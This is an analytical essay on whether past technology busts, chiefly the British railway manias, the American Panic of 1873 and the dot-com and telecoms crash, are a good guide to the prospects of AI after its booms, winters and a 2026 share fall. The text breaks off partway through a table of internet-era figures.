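# Technology busts that preceded success, and whether they are a good guide to AI

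## The argument from past hype, and the question to settle

New technologies often attract more money and confidence than their early results justify, and their promoters promise more than the technology can yet do (hype). When the technology fails to meet those promises in time, share prices, budgets or reputations collapse. Some technologies recover and others never do. British railway shares crashed in 1847 and American internet shares in 2000, and both technologies later changed how whole economies work. Artificial intelligence (AI) has had bold forecasts and lean years since the 1950s, and shares in the companies behind its latest boom fell hard in the autumn of 2026.

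People draw two lessons from this history. One is that AI has always overpromised, so its present promises deserve a discount. The other is that railways and the internet crashed too, so a crash proves nothing about AI. Both have careless versions that are easy to knock down. The careful version of the first goes like this:

1. Since the 1950s, leading AI researchers and their sponsors have announced that human-level machines, or some great commercial payoff, lay a few years or decades ahead.
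2. Most of those announcements proved wrong, although the people who made them knew the field well and had working demonstrations to point to.
3. Today's announcements come from people in much the same position: insiders with impressive demonstrations and a need for funding.
4. So an insider's confidence is poor evidence, and anyone who has taken today's forecasts at face value should lower them.

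Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, encountered the argument in nearly this form. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the cycle behind it, in which an apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies invest heavily, and disappointment follows. Her recent example is the self-driving car, which was supposed to arrive in 2020. This cycle is a reason to give confident forecasts less weight, but it doesn't show that AI will fail.

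The second argument, in its careful version, is shorter:

1. Many railway companies failed after 1847, and many internet companies after 2000.
2. People nevertheless went on to use railways and the internet more than ever, and both technologies changed the economy.
3. So a crash in AI shares would not show that AI is a dead end.

Hackaday's *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (2026) observes that although railway companies may have failed in 1847, the need for railways remained. Some people go further and treat a crash as a normal stage on the way to success. They usually cite the economist Carlota Perez. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* recounts how her 2002 book on bubbles found similar crashes in the Industrial Revolution and in the histories of railways, electricity and the automobile. She argues that the speculation was necessary. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing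 hype* (2024) quotes the commentator Noah Smith, who expects AI to follow the same pattern, with an expensive build-out, a huge bust and then a slow revival.

This bolder claim needs much more support than the careful one. Two examples are enough to show that a technology can crash and still succeed, but not that technologies which crash usually succeed. A list of railways, electricity and cars leaves out everything that crashed and never recovered, and drawing conclusions from it is the error of selection on success. The Economist's column gives examples of omitted cases, such as home 3D printers, carbon nanotubes, and Web3, the attempt to rebuild the web on blockchains.

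The two careful arguments are compatible. The first is about how far to trust forecasters, and the second is about how much to read into a crash. The disagreement starts when people stretch "discount the promises" into "AI will come to nothing", and "a crash proves nothing" into "AI will change everything". The question to settle is how far history supports going beyond the careful arguments in either direction.

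### AI's booms and winters

Researchers launched AI as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and several of its leaders expected quick success. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. According to The Conversation, a 1958 news story had the US Navy promising that the Perceptron, an early learning machine, would lead to machines conscious of their own existence. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. American funding for machine translation dried up after a damning report in 1966, and British support for AI shrank after a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Many histories call the years from about 1974 the first AI winter, a period when funding for AI research and confidence in it fell sharply. A second boom came in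 the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. It collapsed at the end of the decade, and the winter that followed lasted about twenty years. Neural networks, which learn from data, brought AI back in the 2010s. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, AI has attracted far more money than it did in the earlier booms.

The popular version of this story makes the early forecasters look worse than they were. The most quotable forecast is Minsky's supposed claim in *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. He vehemently denied making it, and Muehlhauser found enough errors in the article (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald") to doubt the reporting. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field believed. In it, 27% expected adult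 human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser also concluded that few experts after about 1973 expected human-level AI in the medium term, and that the 1980s boom was mostly about selling useful narrow software. If he is right, the promise of human-level AI failed in one long wave, from 1956 to 1973, and the 1980s failure was of a different promise. The first argument still stands, but it rests on fewer independent failures than "always" suggests.

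The first AI winter is disputed. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the field grew steadily through the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group, which rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. But membership measures interest, and a winter is partly a loss of funding. Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories that relied on large military grants may well have suffered. The 1970s winter was probably real for those laboratories and hardly noticeable elsewhere. Nobody seriously disputes the winter that began in the late 1980s.

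Sceptics have misjudged the cycle as well. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, the review *Ten Years after ImageNet* asked whether a new AI winter was coming after nearly ten years of hype.

### Reference classes and base rates

Both arguments use old cases to predict a new one. Suppose a builder promises to fit a kitchen in six weeks, but 14 of the firm's last 20 kitchens ran late. Those 20 kitchens are the *reference class*, the group of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out. The *base rate* is the share of them that had the outcome being predicted, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. A customer who knows nothing else should put the chance of a late kitchen at about 70%, even if the builder sounds sincere.

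Now suppose that in 5 of the 20 jobs the plumbing stayed where it was, and only 1 of those 5 ran late. If the new job also leaves the plumbing alone, the base rate for running late falls to 20%. The narrower class fits the job better, but the estimate is less reliable because it is based on only five jobs. Most disagreements about reference classes involve this tradeoff between a few cases that closely resemble the new one and many that resemble it less.

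The first argument gets a high failure rate by using AI's own past promises as its class, while the second gets a high success rate by using a handful of famous technologies. Other classes are just as natural. Haigh points out that researchers in the same decades made overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that the technology eventually met and surpassed those predictions. Among computing fields that overpromised in the 1960s, AI is the exception in a group that mostly delivered. All of these fields were hyped, so hype alone did little to distinguish AI from the others. A class of all hyped technologies is hard to measure, although The Economist's column estimated that six in ten of those that fall into disillusionment never come back.

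### Four outcomes that people run together

A base rate is always the rate of something, and people who argue about whether AI will "fail" often have different events in mind. At least four need separating:

- Investors lose money.
- The technology comes into wide use.
- It transforms the economy, meaning that people use it so widely that it measurably changes how the economy works.
- The strongest claims about it come true. For AI these are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and catastrophe, which means AI doing harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity.

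Investors can lose money whether or not any of the other three happens. They lost heavily on British railways, which still transformed the country. They also lost money in the 1890s bust in British bicycle makers, which *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) mentions. People kept riding bicycles, though it would be hard to argue that the bicycle remade the British economy. Investors also lost money on Web3, which has not come into wide use. Investment in expert-system companies in the 1980s produced neither a lasting industry nor a machine with general intelligence.

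Investors could lose money on AI even if AGI arrives, though no past case shows this because AGI has no precedent. Haigh, quoted in the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes*, expects investors in generative AI to be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype, because investors in the hottest areas always are. A technology can also succeed without such losses. The Economist's column cites cloud computing as a technology that went from nothing to wide use with no euphoria or bust.

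People arguing about an AI bubble are therefore often talking about different outcomes. Someone who predicts that AI shares will collapse is talking about the first outcome, while someone who answers "so did railway shares" is talking about the second and third. Both could be right, and neither has yet addressed the fourth.

### Three kinds of bust

Like "fail", "bust" can mean several things. A *financial bust* is a collapse in the prices of shares or debt tied to a technology, whether or not people keep using the technology. A bust can also be a collapse in research funding, or many customers giving up a product after trying it. The three can happen together, but they have different causes, and an observer can learn different things from each.

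Railway crashes were mainly busts of the first kind. Hackaday attributes the one in 1847 to a crisis over the Bank of England's gold reserves, profits that fell short of the promises, and fraud. Only the disappointing profits had much to do with the railways as a business, and even they did not mean that people had no use for trains. The fall in AI shares in late 2026 also had mixed causes. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, closed on 20 November 47% below its October high (Richter, 2026, *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos*). A scandal around its chief executive was part of the reason, but one analyst in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) put more weight on rising interest rates, which make new data centres harder to finance. The size of the fall also depends on the starting point. The Business Times' *Wall Street records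 sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported on 4 December that an index of chip shares had dropped 6.4% in a day but was still up 32% for the year.

AI winters were mainly collapses in research funding. AI was unusually exposed to them because, as Haigh explains, it depended for decades on a few government sponsors and had little to sell to anyone else. Sponsors also had their own reasons for stopping. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, in Edinburgh. In the same year, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work with no direct military purpose, because of Vietnam-era worries about the armed forces' hold over universities. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises an account by the AI researcher James Hendler, who lists the American cuts of the 1970s among the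 causes of the winter of the 1980s. A funding collapse is therefore some evidence that a technology has disappointed, but it also reflects budgets and politics. The present boom relies far more on private capital, so a fall in share prices could now cut research funding directly.

The third kind of bust, disappointed users, bears most closely on whether a technology will spread, and it happened alongside funding cuts in the late 1980s. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes the best-known expert system, which the computer maker DEC used to configure customers' orders. DEC boasted that this program and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it also employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies bought software to automate expertise, then had to hire new experts to keep it running, which few could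 afford for long. An Indian Express column on the current boom, *Could the AI bubble burst?* (2026), cites an MIT report in which 95% of organisations saw no return on their AI spending. The column does not explain how MIT measured return, so the figure is weak evidence, but it is the right kind of evidence for the question of use.

Both camps like to compare an AI winter with the railway crash, but the first was a cut in research grants and the second a collapse in share prices. We can therefore learn little from the winters about what happens to a technology after its shares crash, or from the railway crash about whether AI researchers can deliver what they promise.

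### The order of work

Judging between the two readings takes several interdependent steps. The first is to examine the railway manias and the dot-com crash, which the second argument relies on, and to separate what investors lost from what remained in use. The next is to distinguish slow successes from failures. This takes care because, according to Amara's law, people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, and any promoter with a late product can take comfort in that. The step after that is to examine the technologies that never recovered as closely as the famous survivors.

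It makes sense to count how often hyped technologies recover only after looking at both kinds of case. The count depends on which cases are included, and on whether AI's earlier busts were one technology failing repeatedly or several technologies failing once each. The next step is to look at AI's revenue, users and debts in late 2026. The last is to decide what the answer applies to, since a good estimate of the odds that businesses will adopt AI may be of little use for estimating the odds of AGI or catastrophe.

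## Separating losses from results: the railway manias

Between 1844 and 1846, British promoters set up more than a thousand railway companies. Railway shares peaked in August 1845 and fell for almost five years, reaching their low in April 1850. People usually date the crash to 1847, which was one year of that fall. Over the same five years, the country's railway network grew to more than two and a half times its length. Whether this Railway Mania was a success depends on whether one judges it by what promoters promised, what investors paid, what companies built, who used the railways, or how and when it affected the economy.

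### The promises and the bill

Hardly anyone at the time added up what the new railways as a whole were supposed to earn. Odlyzko (2010), a mathematician who studies the history of bubbles, reconstructs the total in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. In 1845 Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway, which took in £6 million a year. Enthusiasts talked of replacing most of the 25,000 miles of toll roads with railways within five or six years, at a cost of perhaps £400 million. Shareholders had also come to think of 10% as a proper dividend, because a few established lines paid it. Government bonds paid about 3%. If running costs took a third of revenue, a 10% return on £400 million required revenue of £60 million a year, which was ten times what the railways took in during 1845 and about as much as the national government raised in taxes.

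Railway investors put down a deposit, usually 10% of the share price, and had to pay the rest in instalments, known as "calls", as construction went on. Spending therefore peaked in 1847, two years after share prices. That year the companies spent about £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. Almost all of the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

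Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, give the index of railway shares as 1,984 at its peak and 673 at its low, a fall of 66%. Charlotte Brontë's £50 shares in the York and North Midland Railway fell further, from a high of £120 to £20 when she wrote about them at the end of 1849. In lecture slides titled *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) estimated that investors lost about a third of the roughly £200 million that went into the lines, and that society lost only part of what investors did. The estimate is rough, but people and coal kept travelling on lines that paid their owners badly.

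### What Britain got for the money

Parliament had to approve each line, because companies needed legal power to make landowners sell. It authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. About half of this mileage was open by the end of 1850. Companies finished a little more over the next few years and abandoned the rest, though some of those routes were revived decades later. Shareholders had lost their enthusiasm well before the building stopped, but companies had already spent so much that a small return on a finished line looked better than nothing.

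The figures below, from Odlyzko, cover the whole United Kingdom.

| Year | Miles open | Investment in the year (£m) | Revenue (£m) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1847 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 8.4 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 11.3 | 20.5 | 2,476 |
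| 1860 | 10,433 | 10.9 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Railway revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857, even as share prices collapsed, and doubled between 1845 and 1850. Shareholders suffered because mileage rose faster than revenue. Revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856. Most passengers made short journeys, and a growing share travelled third class. Freight revenue overtook passenger revenue in 1852.

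The network was wasteful. Odlyzko (2016) says that both contemporaries and modern observers have thought so, although he suspects that central planners in the 1840s would have done even worse. Many of the lines that Britain closed in the 1960s were duplicates or could never have made a profit. But trains still run on some of the main lines of the 1840s, and Hackaday contrasts this durability with the short life of data-centre equipment.

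At the height of construction in 1847, Odlyzko estimates, the railways had about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers. Railway investment then fell by 70% between 1847 and 1850, which Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, blames for a severe recession. It was probably not the only cause, since the British economy still rose and fell with the harvest. From about 1850, growth was faster and steadier for some 25 years, and people have argued since that decade about how much of this the railways caused. They did meet a real need, since coal had previously doubled in price within about a dozen miles of the mine.

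The enthusiasts were roughly right about how large the railways would become, but wrong by decades about when. The network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, close to what they had expected by 1850. James Morrison, a rich merchant and member of Parliament, got the timing right. He suggested in 1846 that within 20 or 30 years the railways might have absorbed £560 million of capital and be earning £28 million a year in profit. The railways passed the first figure in 1872 and the second in 1875, too late for investors who needed dividends in 1850.

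### A forecast that investors could have checked

Promoters did not simply make up their traffic figures. They hired specialists known as traffic takers, whose forecasts had to survive hostile questioning in Parliament. Odlyzko traces how these forecasts led investors astray:

1. A traffic taker posted observers on the roads for two weeks, day and night, to count stagecoaches. He assumed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse one, then doubled the total, on the theory that a railway would attract more travellers. To this he added the freight that already moved along the route by road.
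2. In the 1830s the method worked. Six lines that made forecasts in 1836 took in 80% of the predicted revenue in 1843, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 they were within 5 or 10% of it. He puts this down to luck, because several mistakes in the method cancelled out. Construction cost twice the estimate, so the six lines earned 4.5% on their capital and not the 10.3% their promoters had promised.
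3. Investors nevertheless came to believe that the forecasts had been too cautious. Railway companies advertised the number of passengers, which had indeed beaten expectations. But these passengers travelled shorter distances than the forecasters had assumed, so revenue had only about matched the forecast. People took the traffic takers' figures as a minimum.
4. In the mid-1840s traffic takers applied the same method to thousands of miles of proposed line at once. Many of these lines would compete for the same travellers. Each forecast could look reasonable while the forecasts together counted the same coach passengers several times.

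The promoters of the line to Harrogate, for example, expected it to take in £20,000 a year, but it took in £10,557. A committee of shareholders blamed the shortfall on competition, because the town had ended up with three railways.

Anyone could have tested the forecasts against the total traffic on the roads. The government taxed stagecoaches by their capacity, so it had a good record of the number of seats. The statistician George Porter used this in a well-known book of 1838 to estimate that coach passengers in England and Wales had travelled about 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that, as the traffic takers did, and charging the usual two pence a mile gives just under £6 million a year in fares. Adding freight in the proportion that railways carried in 1845 brings the total to about £9 million. The traffic takers' forecasts for the lines that Parliament had approved implied at least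 £24 million, and investors needed more than that to get their 10%.

Railways actually took in £14.4 million in 1851, so this test was badly wrong too. It left out continuing growth, above all in freight. Odlyzko's argument still holds, because he needs to show only that the one method with a good record gave impossible results when applied to the whole country, and that investors should therefore have investigated further. But his argument doesn't show that an investor in 1846 could have worked out the outcome from tax returns.

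In October 1846 the science lecturer Dionysius Lardner pointed out in the *Edinburgh Review* that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year to pay even 5%, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He then dropped the subject for lack of space, although the article ran to about 25,000 words. Companies invested well over £100 million more in the next four years. The mania's more powerful critics, including *The Times* and *The Economist*, took the profits for granted and worried that construction would drain capital from the rest of the economy. Morrison even complained that the profits would be too high, which could only encourage people to buy.

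### The people who put up the money

Inexperience probably doesn't explain why none of this reached the investors. Campbell and Turner studied lists of subscribers that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, and found that women and clergymen together supplied 1.2% of the capital and working-class investors about 0.1%. Merchants supplied 30.7%, and gentlemen, nobles and officers 34.3%. The richest 1% of subscribers supplied almost a third of the money, and about a quarter of all members of Parliament subscribed. Businessmen and people who lived near the proposed line tended to choose the better projects, but directors and other insiders did no better than other experienced investors.

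The 1846 list includes only people who subscribed £2,000 or more, which leaves out most small investors. Subscribers could also sell their certificates within weeks, so the lists are a better record of who launched the boom than of who held the shares in 1849. Experienced men may have passed some of the losses on to others.

Still, merchants and politicians had access to the figures and went ahead anyway, which makes the forecasting error harder to blame on ignorance. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, concludes that share prices reflected short-term changes in dividends well but that investors could not predict the longer-term ones. He regards them as rational, given what they expected. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi likewise have a model of railway share prices in which rational investors produce a boom and a crash. Odlyzko objects to the expectations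 themselves, which he thinks simple arithmetic could have refuted. He and Campbell disagree about whether investors were unable to predict the longer-term changes or did not try. Odlyzko is more convincing on the forecasts of £24 million or more, and Campbell on the exact size and date of the fall.

Companies also had their own reasons to build unprofitable lines. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial failure in mid-Victorian Britain*, argue that established railways expanded to keep rivals out and might have lost more by not expanding. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, replies that the established railways started the expansion and carried out most of it. On either account, a company could sensibly build a line that made the industry as a whole poorer.

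### The precedent that misled the investors of 1845

Britain had railway booms before the mania of the 1840s. Promoters floated railway companies during the general investment bubble of the mid-1820s, before the first modern passenger line opened in 1830. A much larger railway boom in the mid-1830s also ended in a crash in share prices. By January 1840, shareholders had paid £18.0 million into the principal lines, excluding the three best, and their shares were worth £14.9 million on the stock market. Some shareholders paid others to take their shares to avoid future calls for money.

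Investors who held on through this railway mania did well. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) follows someone who bought one share in the London and South Western Railway and took up every later offer. By the end of 1843 this investor had paid in £95.5 and owned shares worth £172. Across 52 established railways, dividends rose from 4.3% of paid-up capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in 1847. Odlyzko calls the episode unique among large manias because the crash turned out to have been premature.

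This success did much to cause the later disaster. Investors in 1845 had recently seen critics mock railways, the shares crash, and patient shareholders come out ahead, and they expected to profit in the same way. But the lines of the 1830s had served the busiest routes and had few competitors, whereas the new ones had to share what was left. The earlier case was a poor guide even though it involved the same technology in the same country only ten years before.

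Britain had another railway boom in the 1860s, followed by another crash. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) reports that this boom added about as much mileage as the one in the 1840s. Railways therefore had at least three busts in Britain after they had started to work, and people used them more after each one.

### American lines and the Panic of 1873

British railways followed existing traffic, but in the American West there was often none. Promoters of the lines to the Pacific expected the railway to bring settlers, and the federal government gave the promoters land to sell to farmers. They paid for construction largely by selling bonds, on which interest, unlike dividends, was due whether or not any trains were running.

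Jay Cooke & Company, a Philadelphia bank, was selling bonds for one of these lines, the Northern Pacific, when buyers ran short in 1873. The bank failed that September. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, many other railways defaulted, and the United States entered a depression that lasted until 1879. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875 and finished its line to the Pacific in 1883. The whole American network grew from about 70,000 miles in 1873 to more than 160,000 in 1890.

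In *Railroaded* (2011), the historian Richard White disputes this story of recovery. He argues that the transcontinental lines came decades before the country needed them, that insiders got rich while the companies failed, and that the public paid for it through subsidies and corruption. The lines also hastened the seizure of Native American land and drew farmers, ranchers and miners into producing far more wheat, cattle and silver than markets could absorb. White objects to the timing and location of the lines, not to railways themselves. The claim that they did net harm assumes that the West would have developed better with later lines, which nobody can observe. But his argument exposes a gap in the usual defence of bubbles, because a line that many people used in 1900 may still have been a mistake in 1870.

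WBUR's *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) reports that the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, whose book on the 1873 crisis calls it the first great depression, sees parallels between the private money that poured into railways then and into AI infrastructure now, and that they make him nervous. His worry is mainly about the financing. There the American case is more alarming than the British mania of the 1830s, which shareholders mostly funded, because falling shares make their owners poorer, while bond defaults can also cause the banks that hold the bonds to fail.

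Odlyzko himself doubts that railways are much of a guide to AI. He told The Economist's Schumpeter column, in *A history-lover's guide to the market panic over AI* (2025), that railway companies knew from the start that they would earn money by taking traffic from other forms of transport, and misjudged only how much. With generative AI, he said in March 2025, nobody yet knew the main uses or the source of the profits. He saw closer parallels in the American telegraph and electricity booms. This weakens any inference from the railways' growing traffic to AI's, though it doesn't address Ahamed's concern about a financial crisis.

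### How much the railways changed the economy

Robert Fogel, an economic historian who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, tried to measure how much railways had transformed the American economy. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he imagined the United States of 1890 without railways and asked what it would have cost to move the same farm products by river, canal and wagon. The extra cost, which economists call the social saving, came to less than 3% of that year's national output. New canals and better roads would have reduced it further. Fogel concluded that no single invention, including the railway, had been indispensable to American growth.

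His figure covers only the freight cost of farm products in one year. It leaves out passengers, other goods and any effect the railways had on the pace of invention or the location of industry. It also holds shipments fixed, although many farms would not have existed without a railway nearby to take their crops.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck took up that last point in a 2016 paper. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used those routes to estimate each county's "market access", meaning how cheaply its farmers could reach buyers elsewhere. Farmland became more valuable where access improved between 1870 and 1890. They used that relationship to estimate that removing all the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%, and that extra canals would have made up little of the loss.

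Because farmland was only part of the nation's wealth, Donaldson and Hornbeck convert their 60% loss in its value to a little over 3% of national output a year. This is close to Fogel's figure, though somewhat higher. The main change is that the railways look harder to replace than they did to Fogel, who expected canals to make up much of the loss. Neither estimate includes the gains to manufacturing.

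Railways added 3% to output through farm freight alone, which is enough to call them transformative. On this measure, though, their effect was smaller than their reputation suggests. The estimate is also for 1890, sixty years after the first American lines and seventeen years after the Panic of 1873, when bondholders lost money.

The railways support the careful argument that a technology can survive its investors' losses. But they are weaker evidence of how often that happens than the number of British and American booms suggests. Those booms all involved the same invention and the same need for cheap transport, so they are closer to one recovery than to half a dozen.

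## Separating losses from results: the dot-com crash

The American internet boom of the late 1990s was two booms. Dot-coms, young companies that sold goods or advertising through websites, drew most of the attention, while telecoms companies laid the cables to carry the traffic. Both collapsed after March 2000. The dot-coms lost enormous sums on paper but spent fairly little, whereas the telecoms companies spent heavily on cables that hardly anyone needed yet.

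### What investors lost and what companies spent

People usually date the boom from 9 August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, first sold shares to the public. The NASDAQ Composite, an index of the exchange that listed most young technology companies, closed that day at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and fell to 1,185 by 23 September 2002, a loss of 77%. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by the business scholars Goldfarb and Kirsch, puts the lost market value at $4.4 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until January 2018.

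Companies had never spent most of that $4.4 trillion. If someone buys a share at $86 and it falls to $6, the seller keeps the $86, and any gain that nobody cashed in disappears. Odlyzko estimated real investment at $10–20 billion for the dot-coms and about $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, for the American telecoms companies. His figure for the Railway Mania was about 40% of British GDP. In 2008 he also judged the dot-coms a great success for society, because Yahoo alone was worth more than all the failures had cost. Yahoo then declined, and Verizon bought its main business in 2017 for less than $5 billion, so Amazon or Google would be a better example now.

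### eToys

In early 2000 Toby Lenk, chief executive of the online toy shop eToys, said, "We're losing money fast on purpose, to build our brand." The plan, known as "get big fast", was to sell toys below cost to attract large numbers of customers. More orders would spread the cost of warehouses and delivery, and profits would follow once the company was too big for rivals to catch. Goldfarb and Kirsch found the same reasoning throughout the dot-com sector. Amazon followed much the same plan, so it was not absurd, but it works only as long as investors keep funding the losses.

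In February 2000 eToys shares traded at $86, which valued the company at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. eToys had taken in $30 million in all of 1999. Toys "R" Us took in that much in a single day and made a profit of $376 million that year. Toby Lenk, the chief executive of eToys, claimed that revenue was growing by 40% a month, which would multiply it by 57 in a year. Nobody could know how long such growth would last, yet eToys had to build warehouses for it in advance. It also tried to sell every kind of toy to everyone, when a small and profitable speciality would have been easier to run. By November the shares had fallen to $6.25 and new money was hard to raise. eToys closed in March 2001, with its shares at nine cents.

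Many of the investors who funded the dot-com boom were inexperienced. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10% of their industry's investments in the early 1990s, and recent entrants made 40% in 2000. Goldfarb and Kirsch list four conditions that make a bubble more likely: novice investors, uncertainty about profits, companies tied to a single technology, and persuasive stories. But a boom can also go badly wrong with experienced investors, as the railway boom did.

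### A growth rate that was out of date

Telecoms companies claimed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The claim came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecoms company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet networks. In messages to a network engineers' mailing list in 2010, Odlyzko traced it from Mike O'Dell, UUNet's chief scientist, through a white paper by the software company Inktomi, to a report that the US Department of Commerce published in April 1998. He added that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, but the press and the public took them to mean traffic on the whole internet. In *Growth in the "New Economy"*, the economist Galbi quotes a similar claim by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

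The claim had been roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when the public first discovered the web and traffic doubled every three or four months. But Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), both then at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that growth had already slowed to about 100% a year.

The US government funded the internet's backbone, the long-distance links that connect smaller networks, until the end of 1994, and engineers measured its traffic accurately. Private companies then took over and published little, so Coffman and Odlyzko gathered records from institutions that did publish. These records showed no sign of explosive growth. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko reported that traffic on the Swiss university network's link to the United States had grown by a steady 88% a year for almost five years, with only a brief spurt when the network tripled the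 link's capacity. British universities doubled the capacity of their American link in May 1998 and announced that users had quickly taken it up. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. This undermined the popular belief that users would fill any capacity as soon as it existed.

Odlyzko also offered a simpler check. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17-million-fold. Each of 500 million users would then have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users at the time had modems that could carry 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

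Over five years, the two growth rates produce very different amounts of traffic. Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, which is annual growth by a factor of 2^3.65, or about 12.6.

| Years elapsed | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days | Traffic if it doubles every year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 times | 2 times | 6 |
| 2 | 158 times | 4 times | 39 |
| 3 | 1,980 times | 8 times | 247 |
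| 4 | 24,800 times | 16 times | 1,550 |
| 5 | 312,000 times | 32 times | 9,740 |

Coffman and Odlyzko put American backbone traffic at 2,500–4,000 terabytes (trillions of bytes) in December 1997, and Odlyzko later put it at 80,000–140,000 in December 2002. Using the midpoints, traffic grew 34-fold, roughly doubling each year. At UUNet's rate it would have reached a billion terabytes a month. The estimates are rough, and "doubling" covers anything from 70% to 150% growth a year. Some experts thought the estimates were too low. According to Caslon, an Australian research firm, the internet pioneer Lawrence Roberts believed that traffic was quadrupling each year by early 2001, still less than a third of UUNet's rate, and would continue to do so until 2008.

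Many engineers knew that the claim was false. Industry veterans told Odlyzko that by the late 1990s, engineers at large companies could tell from the traffic they exchanged with UUNet that its traffic was not growing so fast (*Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, 2010). Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession. Others found the story useful because managers who believed in such rapid growth were less likely to examine expansion budgets closely. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold each year. In late 2000, Odlyzko persuaded its staff that traffic was only doubling each year. Many seemed disappointed, although AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold and the lower figure meant that the company was gaining on its rivals.

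### More fibre than anyone could use

The United States already had far too much optical fibre in 2000, when James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic growth at this rate proved the country would run short. According to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, American companies increased their long-distance fibre mileage fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same years engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own signal, which raised a strand's potential capacity about 100 times. Together these changes multiplied potential capacity by about 500, while demand grew only fourfold.

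Total demand grew so little, even though internet traffic doubled every year, because the internet was still a small part of the network. At the end of 1997 it used about 10% of long-distance capacity. Voice calls used 45% and grew by about 10% a year, and private company lines used the other 45% and grew by about 40%. At those rates, total demand would grow almost exactly fourfold in four years (0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 4). The builders had assumed an internet growth rate that was several times too high, and they wrongly applied it to the whole network.

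By 2002 a single strand of fiber could in principle carry 800 billion bits per second, while all American backbone traffic averaged about 300 billion. The comparison exaggerates the surplus, because networks need spare room at busy hours and cables on many routes. A strand also carries nothing until a company installs expensive equipment at each end. But the surplus was still large enough to ruin its owners. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after a huge accounting fraud was exposed.

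### What kept growing through the crash

Internet use hardly slowed. The figures below compare the NASDAQ's value at the end of each year with Odlyzko's estimates of internet traffic that December and the online share of American retail sales in the fourth quarter. The retail figures come from *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026) in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database.

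| Year | NASDAQ Composite | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Online share of US retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4,069 | 10,000–16,000 | 0.6% |
| 2000 | 2,471 | 20,000–35,000 | 1.0% |
| 2001 | 1,950 | 40,000–70,000 | 1.2% |
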